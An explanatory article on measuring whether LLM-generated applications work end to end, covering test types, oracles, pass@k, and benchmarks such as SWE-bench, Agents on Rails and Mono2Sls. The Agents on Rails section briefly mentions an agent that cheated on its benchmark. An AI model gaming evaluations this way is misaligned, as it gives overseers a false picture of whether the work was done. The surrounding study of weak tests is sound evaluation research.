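# Measuring whether LLM-generated software works end to end

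## What it means for a generated application to work

Large language models (LLMs) can write a complete application from a description in ordinary language, including the pages a user sees, the server behind them, the database tables, and the files that start the application. Evaluating such an application means finding out whether it does what the description asked for. Researchers mostly use automated checks for this, because a model produces software much faster than people can try it out. A linter reads the source code without running it, a unit test calls one function, and a browser test starts the entire application and clicks through it as a user would. Because these checks cover different amounts of the application, the same software can do well on one and badly on another.

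### The parts of an application

Source code is only one part of a working application. The Twelve-Factor App, a guide for developers of software that runs as a service, also lists dependencies, configuration and backing services. Dependencies are the specific versions of outside libraries that the code calls. Configuration is the settings that change from one installation to the next, such as a port number or a database password. A backing service is a separate program that the application uses while it runs, typically a database and often also a mail or payment service. In *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), models must build 100 web applications, 28 of which need e-mail, payments through Stripe, or both.

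*RepoGenesis* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar task for microservices, small servers that other programs call. The model gets a requirements document and has to return a full repository (the project's folder of files) containing source code, configuration, a dependency list, database setup scripts where the service needs them, and a start script with a single command. A fault in any of these can stop the whole service from working. Some of the generated repositories had a missing or malformed start script. Others used syntax from an outdated framework version, which looks correct but crashes when it runs. When Peng and colleagues sorted 277 failures by cause, half came from inconsistencies between files and almost a quarter from dependencies. Human engineers have similar problems. In *Larger Testing*, a chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, Graves names configuration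 changes as the main reason for Google's major outages.

Other programs reach a server over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Each request has a method, such as GET for reading or POST for creating something, and a path. An endpoint is one method combined with one path, so `POST /todos` and `GET /todos` are different endpoints with the same path. The API contract is an agreement on which endpoints exist, what input they take, what they return, which status codes signal success or failure, and who has access. Developers often write it as a structured text file in the format defined by the OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.0*, with fields for paths, operations, server addresses and security mechanisms. With that file, a person or a program can use the service without seeing its source code. Testers can also write tests before the model generates any code, because the contract specifies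 where to send each request and what form the response should take.

### Kinds of test

A unit test runs one function or component alone. Testers often replace slow or awkward dependencies, such as a database or a credit card service, with stand-ins. Trenk and Bly, in *Test Doubles*, compare a stand-in to a stunt double in a film and give the example of an in-memory database that behaves roughly like the real one. An integration test runs a few components together, such as the server with its actual database. An end-to-end test uses the running application from outside, as a user or client program would, and checks the result.

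The boundaries between these kinds of test are not sharp. Bender, in *Testing Overview*, draws them by how much code a test validates, while Fowler (2021), in *On the Diverse And Fantastical Shapes of Testing*, complains that it is unclear what difference people see between unit and integration tests. For generated software, it matters more whether the tester has to know the code's internals. According to Bender, Google aims for roughly 80 percent unit tests, 15 percent integration tests and 5 percent end-to-end tests because small tests run fast and make faults easy to locate. That mix suits engineers who maintain code they know, but evaluators of a generated application cannot write unit tests for its functions in advance because the model chooses the function names. The same model usually writes the unit tests that come with the application, so they may share its mistakes. Graves describes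 this risk with human engineers. An engineer who misunderstands how a dependency behaves will build the same misunderstanding into its stand-in, and the test will pass.

### The sequence of checks

One can put the common checks in order, from those that touch the least of the application to those that touch the most.

1. The code parses, meaning that it follows the grammar of its programming language.
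2. It passes the linter, a program that looks for errors in source code or configuration files without running them.
3. It builds: the tools can fetch its dependencies and, where the language requires it, compile the code.
4. It deploys: the application installs on a machine and starts, though studies differ on what else they require.
5. It exposes the required endpoints.
6. It behaves correctly through those endpoints. Good requests get the right answer and have the right lasting effect, and bad requests get the agreed error.
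7. It serves a whole user task, such as signing up, adding an item and finding it again later.

Not all of these checks are necessary. A linter may object to an unused variable in a program that runs perfectly, so a clean result is only a good sign. The files the application uses must parse, build and deploy. Tran and colleagues score deployment as a requirement, so if an application does not start, all its user tasks count as failed. The fifth check is necessary when other programs rely on the contract, because a missing endpoint breaks them. It is unnecessary when only the application's own web page calls the service, because the model's choice of endpoint names then makes no difference to someone using the page. Correct behaviour is necessary in either case. The seventh check comes closest to what a customer means by "it works", but it covers only the tasks that testers tried, under the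 load they applied.

A program can pass all of the first five checks and still return wrong answers, so even together they are not sufficient. Peng and colleagues report that 95.45 percent of the Python repositories produced by GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, deployed. Their source code contained 69.57 percent of the required endpoints, but they scored only 23.67 percent for correct behaviour. With the same model, MetaGPT, an open-source system in which several LLM agents play the roles of a software company, wrote 73.04 percent of the endpoints, yet only 13 percent of its Python repositories deployed. The study counts endpoints by reading the code, so MetaGPT's score includes many endpoints in programs that never started.

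### A to-do service that loses its items

Take an invented case. Someone asks a model for a small service that keeps a to-do list, with one endpoint for adding an item and one for reading the list. The model answers in Python, and the core of the program looks like this:

```python
store = MemoryStore()   # a Python list inside the running process

@app.post("/todos")
def create():
    return store.add(request.json["text"]), 201

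@app.get("/todos")
def show():
    return store.all()
```

The file parses, and the linter finds no undefined names or unused imports. The dependencies install, the process starts and responds on its port, and both endpoints exist. The model also wrote unit tests, which replace `store` with a stand-in database that accepts any item and returns it. The tests pass, but they never use the program's real storage, so they would pass whatever that storage was.

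Suppose a tester sends requests to a generated to-do application from outside. `POST /todos` with the text "buy milk" returns the new item and status 201, HTTP's code for "created". `GET /todos` then returns a list containing the item. An end-to-end test that stopped here would pass. But when the tester restarts the process and repeats the GET, the list is empty. The application had stored its items only in the old process's memory, which the operating system reclaimed when that process ended.

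This situation is common, since installing a new version normally restarts the process. The Twelve-Factor App's *VI. Processes* requires processes to keep no lasting state of their own and to store any data that must persist in a backing service, typically a database. The same fault would also appear if the operator ran two copies of the program to handle more traffic. Each copy would hold its own list, so the milk would be missing whenever the copy without it answered.

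An integration test that looked for the new row in the database could have caught the problem early, because the application has no database. A test that only uses the application from outside has to restart it partway through to catch the problem. Such a test is easy to write, but somebody has to think of it, so "behaves correctly" in the sixth check means only "behaves correctly in the situations that the tests create".

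### The oracle problem

Somebody also has to decide whether an empty list after a restart is wrong, because the person asked for a service that "keeps" a to-do list and did not mention restarts. Software researchers call whatever makes this decision a test oracle. It can be a line in a test that compares two values, a reference program, or a person looking at the screen. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. The paper notes that researchers have worked for decades on generating test inputs automatically but have given much less attention to automating the judgment of outputs.

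Soundness and completeness compare a test oracle D with an ideal oracle G that always gives the right answer. D is sound if every application a that it accepts is correct, or D(a) ⇒ G(a), and complete if it accepts every correct application, or G(a) ⇒ D(a). For a to-do service, a test that checks only that POST returns status 201 is unsound, because it would accept a service that discards every item. A test that accepts only 1 as the first item's identifier, when the contract doesn't specify identifiers, is incomplete, because it rejects a correct service that uses random ones. Unsound tests inflate a model's score and incomplete tests lower it, so the two errors can cancel out in an average over many tests.

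A test needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the program's behavior is correct. Barr and colleagues distinguish oracles that testers specify, for example in a formal description of the program, from oracles that they derive from something else, such as an earlier version of the system. Some faults need no description, because a crash is wrong in nearly any program. When no other oracle is available, a person has to judge. Most of these oracles would miss the fault in the to-do service. The service does not crash, it has no earlier version, and an OpenAPI file has fields for the shape of a response but none for requiring that data still be there the next day. The tester has to infer that requirement from the word "keeps".

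In such cases, Tran and colleagues let a test cover a feature only if the description states it or a qualified engineer would regard it as clearly following from the description. Most engineers would surely say that a to-do list should survive a restart. But two qualified engineers could well disagree about other features, such as whether deleting a user also deletes that user's posts. The score then partly measures whether the model guessed the same way as the person who wrote the test.

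### Counting successes with pass@k

A model that gets the same request twice will usually write two different programs, so evaluators need a measure that allows for luck. The standard one is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated attempts passes all tests. Generating exactly k attempts per problem and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead generate a larger number n, count the c attempts that pass, and compute

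pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance of at least one success, and the benchmark score is the average of this value over all problems.

Suppose a model writes five to-do services and two of them pass, so n = 5 and c = 2. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, the share that passed. For k = 2 there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them consist of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Chen and colleagues show that using the 40 percent success rate to compute 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64 instead gives a biased estimate. This shortcut amounts to putting the first attempt back before drawing the second, so the same failure can be drawn twice, and for k above 1 the result is too low on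 average.

Pass@k depends heavily on the choice of k. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8 percent of their problems with one attempt at each and 70.2 percent with a hundred. But the higher figure applies only if someone can pick the working program out of the hundred, and they compare this to a choice by an oracle that already knows the tests. Pass@1 is therefore the more relevant measure for a customer who receives one application.

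Peng and colleagues apply the measure to whole repositories, which makes it very strict because a repository fails if even one of its sixty tests fails. Their published numbers do not quite fit that definition. With eight Java repositories, all-or-nothing scores would come in steps of 1.25 points for ten attempts each, or 0.25 points for fifty, and Copilot's Java score of 21.45 percent is not a multiple of either. The figures may average something finer, perhaps individual tests. If so, Copilot's 23.67 percent on Python would measure passing tests rather than finished services. The score is far below Copilot's 95.45 percent deployment rate in either case, but what the gap means depends on which was measured.

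### From functions to applications

Codex was tested on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python functions with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, and for some time "evaluating code generation" meant using this benchmark. Later benchmarks asked for more code at once, and *RealBench* (2026) sorts benchmarks into function level, class level (ClassEval, with 100 Python classes) and repository level. SWE-bench (2024), a repository-level benchmark, gives the model a real problem report from one of 12 existing projects and tests the model's change. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) points out that none of these benchmarks test whether a model can build an application from its requirements. The next benchmarks asked for whole repositories but gave the model varying amounts of help, which *Repo0* (2026) compares. Commit0 supplies the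 file layout and function interfaces for the model to fill in, NL2Repo-Bench describes the intended architecture, and RepoCraft gives mostly high-level requirements. In RepoGenesis (Peng et al., 2026) and Vibe Code Bench (Tran et al., 2026), the evaluators start the finished application and test it from outside. RepoGenesis sends requests to the application's endpoints, while Vibe Code Bench has a language model use a browser to complete tasks such as creating an account, writing a post, commenting on it and signing out.

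## What unit tests and small-task scores leave out

A model can write every function in an application correctly, and the application can still fail as soon as someone uses it, because the functions also have to work together. HumanEval and similar benchmarks cannot detect this problem, since each task involves writing only one function. Their tests may also check so little that a wrong function passes. More thorough unit tests would catch more wrong functions, but they would do little to detect correct functions that do not work together.

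### How correct parts make a broken application

Suppose the to-do service gets a web page. The script in the page sends each new item to the server as `{"title": "buy milk"}`, but the server reads a field called `text`. The unit test for the page replaces the server with a stand-in that accepts `title`, and the unit test for the server sends it `text`. Both tests pass, but users of the real application cannot add items. Either name would work if both files used it, so it is hard to say which file is wrong. Such inconsistencies caused half of the failures that Peng and colleagues classified, and there are more opportunities for them as an application grows. Ten files form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, although most pairs never exchange anything.

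A stand-in can also hide failures because it lacks some of the limits and faults of the program it replaces. Suppose the service now stores its items in a PostgreSQL column that holds at most 50 characters, but the unit tests replace the database with a Python list, which accepts text of any length. A test that stores a 200-character item and reads it back will pass, even though the real database would reject it. Similarly, stand-ins for a network usually respond immediately and exactly once, but a real payment service may be slow or report one payment twice. A program that ships an order on every report would then ship the order twice.

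Adnan, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Generate Microservices?*, describe a real example from PiggyMetrics, an open-source personal finance application. Its notification service stores a value called `Frequency` in a MongoDB database and needs small converters to translate the value into a form the database can hold. The researchers had Codex (OpenAI's coding agent, here running GPT-5, not the 2021 model of the same name) rewrite the service. With a short prompt, Codex explored the surrounding code and included the converters. With a longer prompt, which added a summary of the service and mentioned the converters only briefly, Codex left them out, and 12 of the 18 tests failed. Adnan and colleagues call these unit tests, but the tests must have loaded the service's database configuration, or the missing converters would have made no difference. Tests with a stand-in database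 would probably have passed.

Most unit tests don't load any configuration. Suppose the to-do service reads its database address from a setting named `DATABASE_URL`, but the file that starts the service defines `DB_URL`. The unit test for the function that reads the address sets `DATABASE_URL` itself and checks that the function returns it, so the test passes. The real service starts without an address. Somebody will notice if it tries to connect immediately and crashes, but if it connects only when it needs the database, the error won't appear until the first user adds an item. By then, the service will have passed a deployment check that only looks for a running process.

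Some faults appear only after several requests. Suppose the server gives each new item a number one higher than the current length of the list. A user adds milk (number 1) and bread (number 2), deletes the milk, and adds eggs. The list held only the bread, so the eggs also get number 2, and a request to delete item 2 may now remove the bread. The unit test for adding an item passes because it starts with an empty list, as unit tests generally do to keep one test from affecting another, and the numbering is correct until an item is deleted. The test for deleting also passes. To find the fault, a test has to add, delete and add again on the same list. A unit test could do that, but the sequence comes up naturally in an end-to-end test, which follows one user through a session.

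### Tests that accept wrong code

Tests can also miss a fault in the feature they cover. Medeiros, a developer at the consultancy FastRuby.io, built a small example around a support complaint. Somebody signs up with an e-mail address that has capital letters and a trailing space, comes back a week later, types the address in lower case, and is told that no such account exists. One obvious fix tidies the address just before the application saves it. In *Run the Rails Agent Benchmark Yourself* (2026), Medeiros graded this fix with five checks. The two that look at the saved address passed, so the fix would have passed a suite with only those checks. The other three failed. Two of them search for the user by an untidy address, and the fix didn't change how searching works. The third tries to register the same person twice, and the application looks for duplicates before it tidies the new address.

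Benchmark tests have long let some wrong programs pass. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how EvalPlus added a much wider range of test inputs to HumanEval in 2023. The programming tasks stayed the same, so any drop in a model's score came from wrong programs that the original tests had let through. Benchmarks that use whole repositories have also had to strengthen their tests.

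SWE-bench, the benchmark of real problem reports, has attracted the most scrutiny. According to the research group Epoch AI, it grades a model's change, or patch, with two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and must pass once the model has fixed the problem. The second set passes on the old code and must keep passing, which guards against new damage. The tests come from the project itself, often from the same pull request (a proposed change that maintainers review) in which a developer fixed the problem, so they suit that developer's fix. A model may fail them with a correct but different fix, or pass them after fixing only half the problem.

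*UTBoost* (2025) looks for the half-fixes that the original tests missed. It uses GPT-4o to write additional tests, then compares the behaviour of the developers' patch with that of coding agents' patches that passed the original tests. A difference suggests a gap in the original tests. This works only for tasks that at least one agent had passed, which were 224 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite and 81.6 percent of those in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench screened by human reviewers. Tasks with tests too strict for any agent to pass are left out, so UTBoost can only lower scores, even if some deserve to be higher.

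Some tests are too strict. OpenAI explains in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, and that these tests can reject other valid solutions. It adds that problem descriptions, merged code and tests often don't match, because they came out of long conversations between people who were not designing an evaluation. OpenAI reports similar cases in SWE-bench Verified.

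Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10 percent of tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, meaning incorrect, ambiguous or impossible. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, concludes that a substantial share of reported SWE-bench successes come from weak tests or from solutions that leaked into the training data. Both could be right, because a task with a clear description can still have tests that let a bad patch through.

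The evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 contributions by AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

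Maintainers also turn away code that works but is hard to maintain, so the share of faulty patches is presumably smaller than that half. The agents had only one try, whereas a human contributor would get comments and revise, and METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, which makes them old by now. The finding about the benchmark has aged less, because the same patches would still pass its tests if a newer model wrote them.

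### What models leave out of their own tests

People wrote most of the original tests in SWE-bench, but a generated application usually comes with tests that a model wrote. Shi and colleagues studied what such tests leave out. They had four models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash and two smaller open-weight models) write unit tests for 895 complex Java functions from public code, prompting each model in four ways, which produced 14,320 tests.

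Of these, 19.7 percent failed. Some did not compile, others crashed, and 15.6 percent of the failures came from wrong assertions, where the test expected an answer that the function does not give. Tests that pass but leave something out are more troublesome, because a developer at least notices a test that fails.

To find the omissions, the researchers split a unit test into its usual steps: prepare the inputs, call the function and check the result. For the inputs, they listed the unusual values each parameter could take and looked for them in the tests. The tests covered null (a missing value) in 34.8 percent of the cases where it applied, empty values in 38.8 percent and negative numbers in 23.8 percent. Coverage was above 93 percent for true-or-false parameters, which have only two possible values.

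The call and the result were assessed with mutation testing, which plants known faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them. The tests scored only 0.100 out of 1 on catch blocks, which handle errors. They did much better at checking results, but when a function returned an object with several fields, they tended to check the object coarsely and skip the values inside it.

The usual measures of test quality don't reveal these gaps. Line coverage, for example, is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, so a test with ordinary inputs can get the same coverage as one that also tries null if both run the same lines. Shi and colleagues chose functions from the most complex five percent, and that complexity might explain some omissions, but the same gaps appeared to a lesser degree in 700 simpler functions.

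The to-do service has a fault of this sort. Its code for adding an item reads `request.json["text"]`, which works for every request that contains a text. If a client sends `{}`, Python raises an error, and the client gets HTTP status 500, which signals a failure inside the server, instead of a message that the text is missing. A test suite that sends only "buy milk" runs every line of the function without exposing the fault. The fault is confined to one function, so a unit test could easily catch it if the model wrote one for this case.

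### Small tasks and feature tickets

If small tasks leave out so much, scores should fall as tasks get larger. *Agents on Rails* tests agents on both small and larger tasks. The agents change existing applications built with Ruby on Rails, a web application framework, which is easier to grade than building new ones.

In its first stage, *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) gave eight models 21 "atomic" tasks on the Writebook application, with three runs per task. Each task depends on a single feature of Rails. Hidden tests check what the changed application does, not how the model wrote the code. Claude Opus 5 did best, solving 58 of 63 runs (92 percent). Six of the tasks were solved by every model in every run. The hardest task was a bug about embedded images, which was a bigger job than it looked because the visible fault hides another one.

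The second stage has 20 feature tickets for Fizzy, a task-board application, written as a product manager would write them. According to Ruby on Rails' *Rails and AI*, a run passes only if the application's own test suite and the ticket's hidden checks all pass. In a later *Agents on Rails* report, Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026) found that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 35 percent of its runs at its default effort and 53 percent at maximum. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts.

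The 92 and 35 percent figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different models working on different applications, under somewhat different rules for passing. Four of the eight models in the first report also took part in the second stage, and comparing each of them with itself removes the difference in models.

| Model | Atomic tasks, default effort | Feature tickets, default effort | Feature tickets, maximum effort |
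|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 25% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 13% | 13% (its default is the maximum) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 0% | 27% |

All four models scored much lower on feature tasks than on atomic tasks, and their ranking changed. Kimi K3 was within two points of Claude Opus 5 on atomic tasks but solved about half as many feature runs at default effort. This is not a controlled comparison, because Fizzy may be a harder application to work on than Writebook. Each feature score also comes from only 60 runs, and Ruby on Rails warns that differences of a few points are noise.

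Part of a drop like this comes from needing every change in a feature to be right. If a feature needs n separate changes and a model gets each one right with probability 0.92, independently of the others, it gets them all right with probability 0.92ⁿ. That is 66 percent for five changes and 43 percent for ten, and it falls to Claude Opus 5's 25 percent between 16 and 17 changes. This calculation assumes that correct changes always work together. If they sometimes don't, fewer changes would produce the same drop.

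The independence assumption is doubtful, though. Independent errors would show up in different places each time, but Kryukov and colleagues found that models repeated their failures. Claude Fable 5.1 failed the same tickets on the same check at both default and maximum effort, and Gemini 3.8 Flash kept failing at the same spots on 16 of the 20 tickets. These models seem to consistently overlook something. A low score on large tasks can also mean that the model stopped too early, which was at least part of GPT-5.6 Luna's problem. At default effort, it spent about three minutes on each run and finished none of its 60 runs. At maximum effort, it spent 19 minutes on each run, ran the test suite five times as often and finished 16.

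A score of zero can also mean that the grader was wrong. While investigating an agent that had cheated, Kryukov and colleagues noticed that their own software restored the application's original tests before grading. This makes sense for a small bug fix, because the tests define what the application should do. But a new feature often changes what the application should do, and a developer would update the old tests to match. Agents that had finished the feature and updated the tests scored zero because the restored test failed on the new code. The team regraded every run of the second stage.

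### When the broader test gives the higher score

Adnan and colleagues found that scores were higher on checks that covered more of an application, the reverse of the results so far. They took four existing microservice systems, two open source and two from student coursework, and removed three services from each, one at a time. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Code Qwen) wrote 144 replacements in total.

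In half of the runs, the agents extended the existing system. The researchers deleted only the missing service's directory, so the agents could read everything else, including the service's original unit tests, which the researchers used for grading. With the short prompt, the three agents averaged between 50 and 76 percent. In the other half, the researchers also deleted the configuration and other services' calls to the missing one, and the agents had to build it from the requirements alone. The researchers graded these runs with integration tests, which were the tests of neighbouring services that use the missing one. The averages across both kinds of prompt ranged from 81 to 98 percent.

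The tests explain at least some of why agents appeared to do better work with less information. In Train-Ticket, a large booking system, the original unit tests for the payment service refer to classes named `Money` and `AddMoneyRepository`. Codex, working from requirements, called its versions `MoneyTransaction` and `MoneyTransactionRepository`. The researchers judged its payment code to be correct, but the old unit tests would all have failed because they could not compile against it. The study therefore switched to the neighbouring services' tests when agents built from requirements, since those tests depend on the answers the service returns and not on its class names.

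The two methods can give very different scores, as they did for TeamSync, one of the student projects. With the longer prompt, Codex scored 0 percent on the unit tests when it extended the system and 100 percent on the integration tests when it built from requirements. Every agent scored 100 percent on the integration tests with either prompt. The unit-test scores were all 0, 33.3 or 66.7 percent, as they would be if each of the three services passed or failed as a block. A compilation error would make a whole service fail, and the score would then be a poor measure of how much of the service worked.

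There are also reasons to doubt the high scores. On the integration tests for Train-Ticket, the original human-written code scored 81.5 percent, while most of the agents' versions scored 97 percent. It seems more likely that these scores partly reflect something else, such as faults elsewhere in the system, than that the agents wrote better services than the originals. Tests of neighbouring services also cover only what those services use, and any test that replaces the missing service with a stand-in will pass whatever the agent wrote. The tests do meet the fairly low bar of detecting a missing service, since Code Qwen scored only 33.3 percent on Train-Ticket with the short prompt after stopping on at least one service without writing any code.

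A broader test suite is certain to score no higher than a narrower one only if it includes all of the narrower suite's tests and a program must pass every test in a suite to count as passing. Neither condition holds for the unit and integration tests in this study, where each score is the share of a different set of tests that passed. A service that passes 6 of 10 unit tests may well pass 9 of 10 integration tests. A broad test runs much of the application, but it isn't necessarily strict, since it may check only for status 201.

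Adnan and colleagues found a statistically significant average gap of 34 percentage points between their two scenarios. But the agents' information, their task and the tests all differed between the scenarios, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gap. Separating their effects would require running the unit tests and the integration tests on the same generated services.

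## Six migrated applications measured by linting, deployment, API coverage and end-to-end tests

Unlike Adnan and colleagues, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Mono2Sls*, applied all of their measures to the same generated applications: linting, deployment, API coverage and end-to-end tests. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who introduced HumanEval.)

### The task and the systems

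The task was to move existing backends to Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform. Each backend started as a monolith, a single program that handles every request. The new version had to be serverless, which means AWS starts a small function when a request comes in, so the customer doesn't have to keep a server running. Each endpoint has its own function. A service named API Gateway receives each HTTP request and passes it to the right function, which runs on another service, Lambda. An infrastructure template, written in the format of AWS's Serverless Application Model (SAM), lists the functions, their paths, the database tables and the permissions.

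A migrated application is easier to judge than one built from a description, because the old program shows what each request should return. The API contract also matters more in a migration, because programs that called the old backend will keep calling the same endpoints.

Real monoliths rarely have a serverless counterpart to compare with, so the researchers started with serverless applications and turned them into monoliths. They went through the top 270 repositories in AWS's collection of sample applications, found 12 that met their criteria and chose six: a to-do list, a shopping cart, a bookstore, a coffee shop, an airline booking system and an e-commerce backend. They merged each application's functions into one program, replaced AWS's login service with ordinary login code, and converted background work into direct calls. The resulting monoliths each have between 601 and 3,623 lines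 of code. Together they have 76 endpoints, not counting those for login.

These monoliths are probably easier to migrate than real ones. Each began as a serverless application, so it can be split up cleanly, and the researchers left traces of the old background work in the code for their system to find. The original applications are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

The researchers' own system, Mono2Sls, starts with a conventional program that reads the source code and lists its endpoints and the calls between files. Four LLM agents then work in turn. The first plans the functions and cloud resources, the second writes the functions, and the third writes the template. The fourth runs 11 checks for mismatches between plan, code and template, and fixes any it finds. The researchers ran Mono2Sls once with DeepSeek-V3.2 and once with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

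They compared it with a single-agent baseline, in which one agent does all the work. This agent had the same source code analysis, AWS reference notes and tools, but less detailed instructions and no final round of checks. It also ran with both models. Two commercial coding tools, Cursor (with Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6), received only the source code and a short prompt. The researchers also ran an ablation, in which they removed the code analysis and the planning agent from their system to find out how much these parts contribute. They used Sonnet 4.6 for the rest of the system.

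### The four measures

Chen and colleagues define their measures as follows.

1. The validation pass rate is the share of projects whose template passes two tools, `sam validate` and the template linter cfn-lint. AWS describes `sam validate` as checking only that the template is valid JSON or YAML, so cfn-lint presumably does most of the work.
2. The deployment success rate is the share of projects that meet three conditions. The command `sam build` must prepare the code without an error, `sam deploy` must create every resource without AWS undoing the attempt, and the functions must then respond without systematic failures, such as status 502 for every request. The researchers inspected the errors themselves to tell systematic failures from isolated bugs.
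3. API coverage compares the generated endpoints with the 76 required ones and combines missing and extra endpoints into an F1 score.
4. The end-to-end pass rate is the share of end-to-end tests that pass against the deployed application.

GPT-5.4 wrote 145 tests from the monoliths' API contracts, and experts reviewed them. The main score uses the 121 tests that apply to every system, of which 99 are core tests that create, read, update and delete data and 22 are robustness tests that try edge cases. The remaining tests cover login endpoints (18) and background work (6), which only some of the generated applications have. All tests ran on live AWS infrastructure with a real database. The researchers wrote an adapter that logs in by whichever method an application uses, so the tests themselves stay the same.

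The results are below. Chen and colleagues report percentages for each application, and the counts of passed tests follow from these.

| System | Valid templates | Deployed applications | API coverage (F1) | End-to-end tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mono2Sls, Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.987 | 80 of 121 (66.1%) |
| Mono2Sls, DeepSeek | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1.000 | 78 of 121 (64.5%) |
| Single agent, Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.974 | 21 of 61 (34.4%) |
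| Single agent, DeepSeek | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.994 | 19 of 55 (34.5%) |
| Ablation, Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.915 | 23 of 60 (38.3%) |
| Claude Code | 3 of 6, then 6 after expert fixes | 6 of 6 after expert fixes | 0.889 | 74 of 121 (61.2%) |
| Cursor | 2 of 6, then 6 after expert fixes | 6 of 6 after expert fixes | 0.884 | 65 of 121 (53.7%) |

The single agents and the ablation have fewer tests in the last column because the researchers could not test applications that did not deploy.

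### Valid templates that did not deploy

All 18 templates produced by the two single agents and the ablation passed validation, but only nine of the applications deployed. The perfect validation score is unsurprising because these systems had a tool that runs cfn-lint and could correct their templates until it found no more errors. Cursor and Claude Code did not get this tool, and at least half of their templates were invalid.

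The failures in the single agents' applications came from mistakes in setting up Cognito, AWS's login service, and from errors in the API definition. Both models made the same Cognito mistake in the e-commerce application, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the single-agent method was at fault rather than a particular model. For the ablation, they name one fault for each of the three failed applications: a missing environment variable in the bookstore, conflicting path parameters in the coffee shop, and a wrong layer directory in the airline system.

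This invented template for the to-do service could have all three faults:

```yaml
Resources:
  Shared:
    Type: AWS::Serverless::LayerVersion
    Properties:
      ContentUri: shared/
  GetTodo:
    Type: AWS::Serverless::Function
    Properties:
      CodeUri: get_todo/
      Handler: handler.lambda_handler
      Runtime: python3.12
      Layers: [!Ref Shared]
      Events:
        Api:
          Type: Api
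          Properties: {Path: "/todos/{id}", Method: get}
  GetNotes:
    Type: AWS::Serverless::Function
    Properties:
      CodeUri: get_notes/
      Handler: handler.lambda_handler
      Runtime: python3.12
      Events:
        Api:
          Type: Api
          Properties: {Path: "/todos/{todoId}/notes", Method: get}
```

An environment variable is a named setting that a function reads while it runs. Suppose the code in `get_todo/` looks up the name of its database table with `os.environ["TABLE_NAME"]`. The template doesn't define `TABLE_NAME`, but cfn-lint won't report an error, because it reads only the template and not the Python file that uses the name, and a function without environment variables is valid. AWS will also create the function, and the first request will fail, because the code retrieves the value by name when it runs, as AWS's *Working with Lambda environment variables*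 explains.

A linter can detect some other mistakes with environment variables. For example, Lambda does not let a template set reserved names such as `AWS_REGION`, and a linter needs only a fixed list to check for them. Setting reserved names was among the common errors that validation found in the commercial tools' templates.

The conflicting path parameters are `{id}` and `{todoId}`. Both stand for the part of the path after `/todos/`, where API Gateway accepts only one variable name. In *Can you have multiple dynamic paths in API Gateway*, a question on AWS's support forum, a developer reports the resulting error and says the same pattern had worked on Google's cloud. In another forum post, *Deployment error*, a developer had used `api/devices/{id}` for one method and `api/devices/{DId}` for another. The tool packaged and uploaded everything, and the error came only when AWS tried to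 create the resources.

Each path is valid by itself. According to AWS's *Api*, a path is a string that must start with a slash, and SAM can gather the paths of all functions into one OpenAPI document. AWS's linter, cfn-lint, mainly checks templates against the schemas of individual resource types, and a schema that accepts any path starting with a slash accepts both. Chen and colleagues describe all three faults as mismatches between code and template that cfn-lint cannot detect. That seems too strong for this fault, because both paths are in the template and a linter could find the conflict with a rule that compares them.

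A layer is a package of code that several functions share. Lambda unpacks it into `/opt`, but Python looks for shared code only in the folders there that AWS's *Packaging your layer content* lists, including `/opt/python`. The airline system's layer had one folder too many, a fault the study calls double-nesting. The same fault in the to-do service might put the shared file at `shared/python/python/helpers.py`. Lambda would unpack it to `/opt/python/python/helpers.py`, and `import helpers` would fail in every function that uses the layer. This can happen if the model puts the code in a `python` folder and a build script adds another. The template specifies only the outer folder, `shared/`, which is correct. To find the fault, a tool would have to check the folder's contents against the paths Python searches.

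Cursor and Claude Code each failed to deploy two applications because of wrong layer directories. Chen and colleagues list these failures in their deployment table under output without any fixes, but describe them in the text as occurring after experts had repaired the templates. The figures therefore can't show whether cfn-lint rejected any templates that would have deployed.

### API coverage and behaviour

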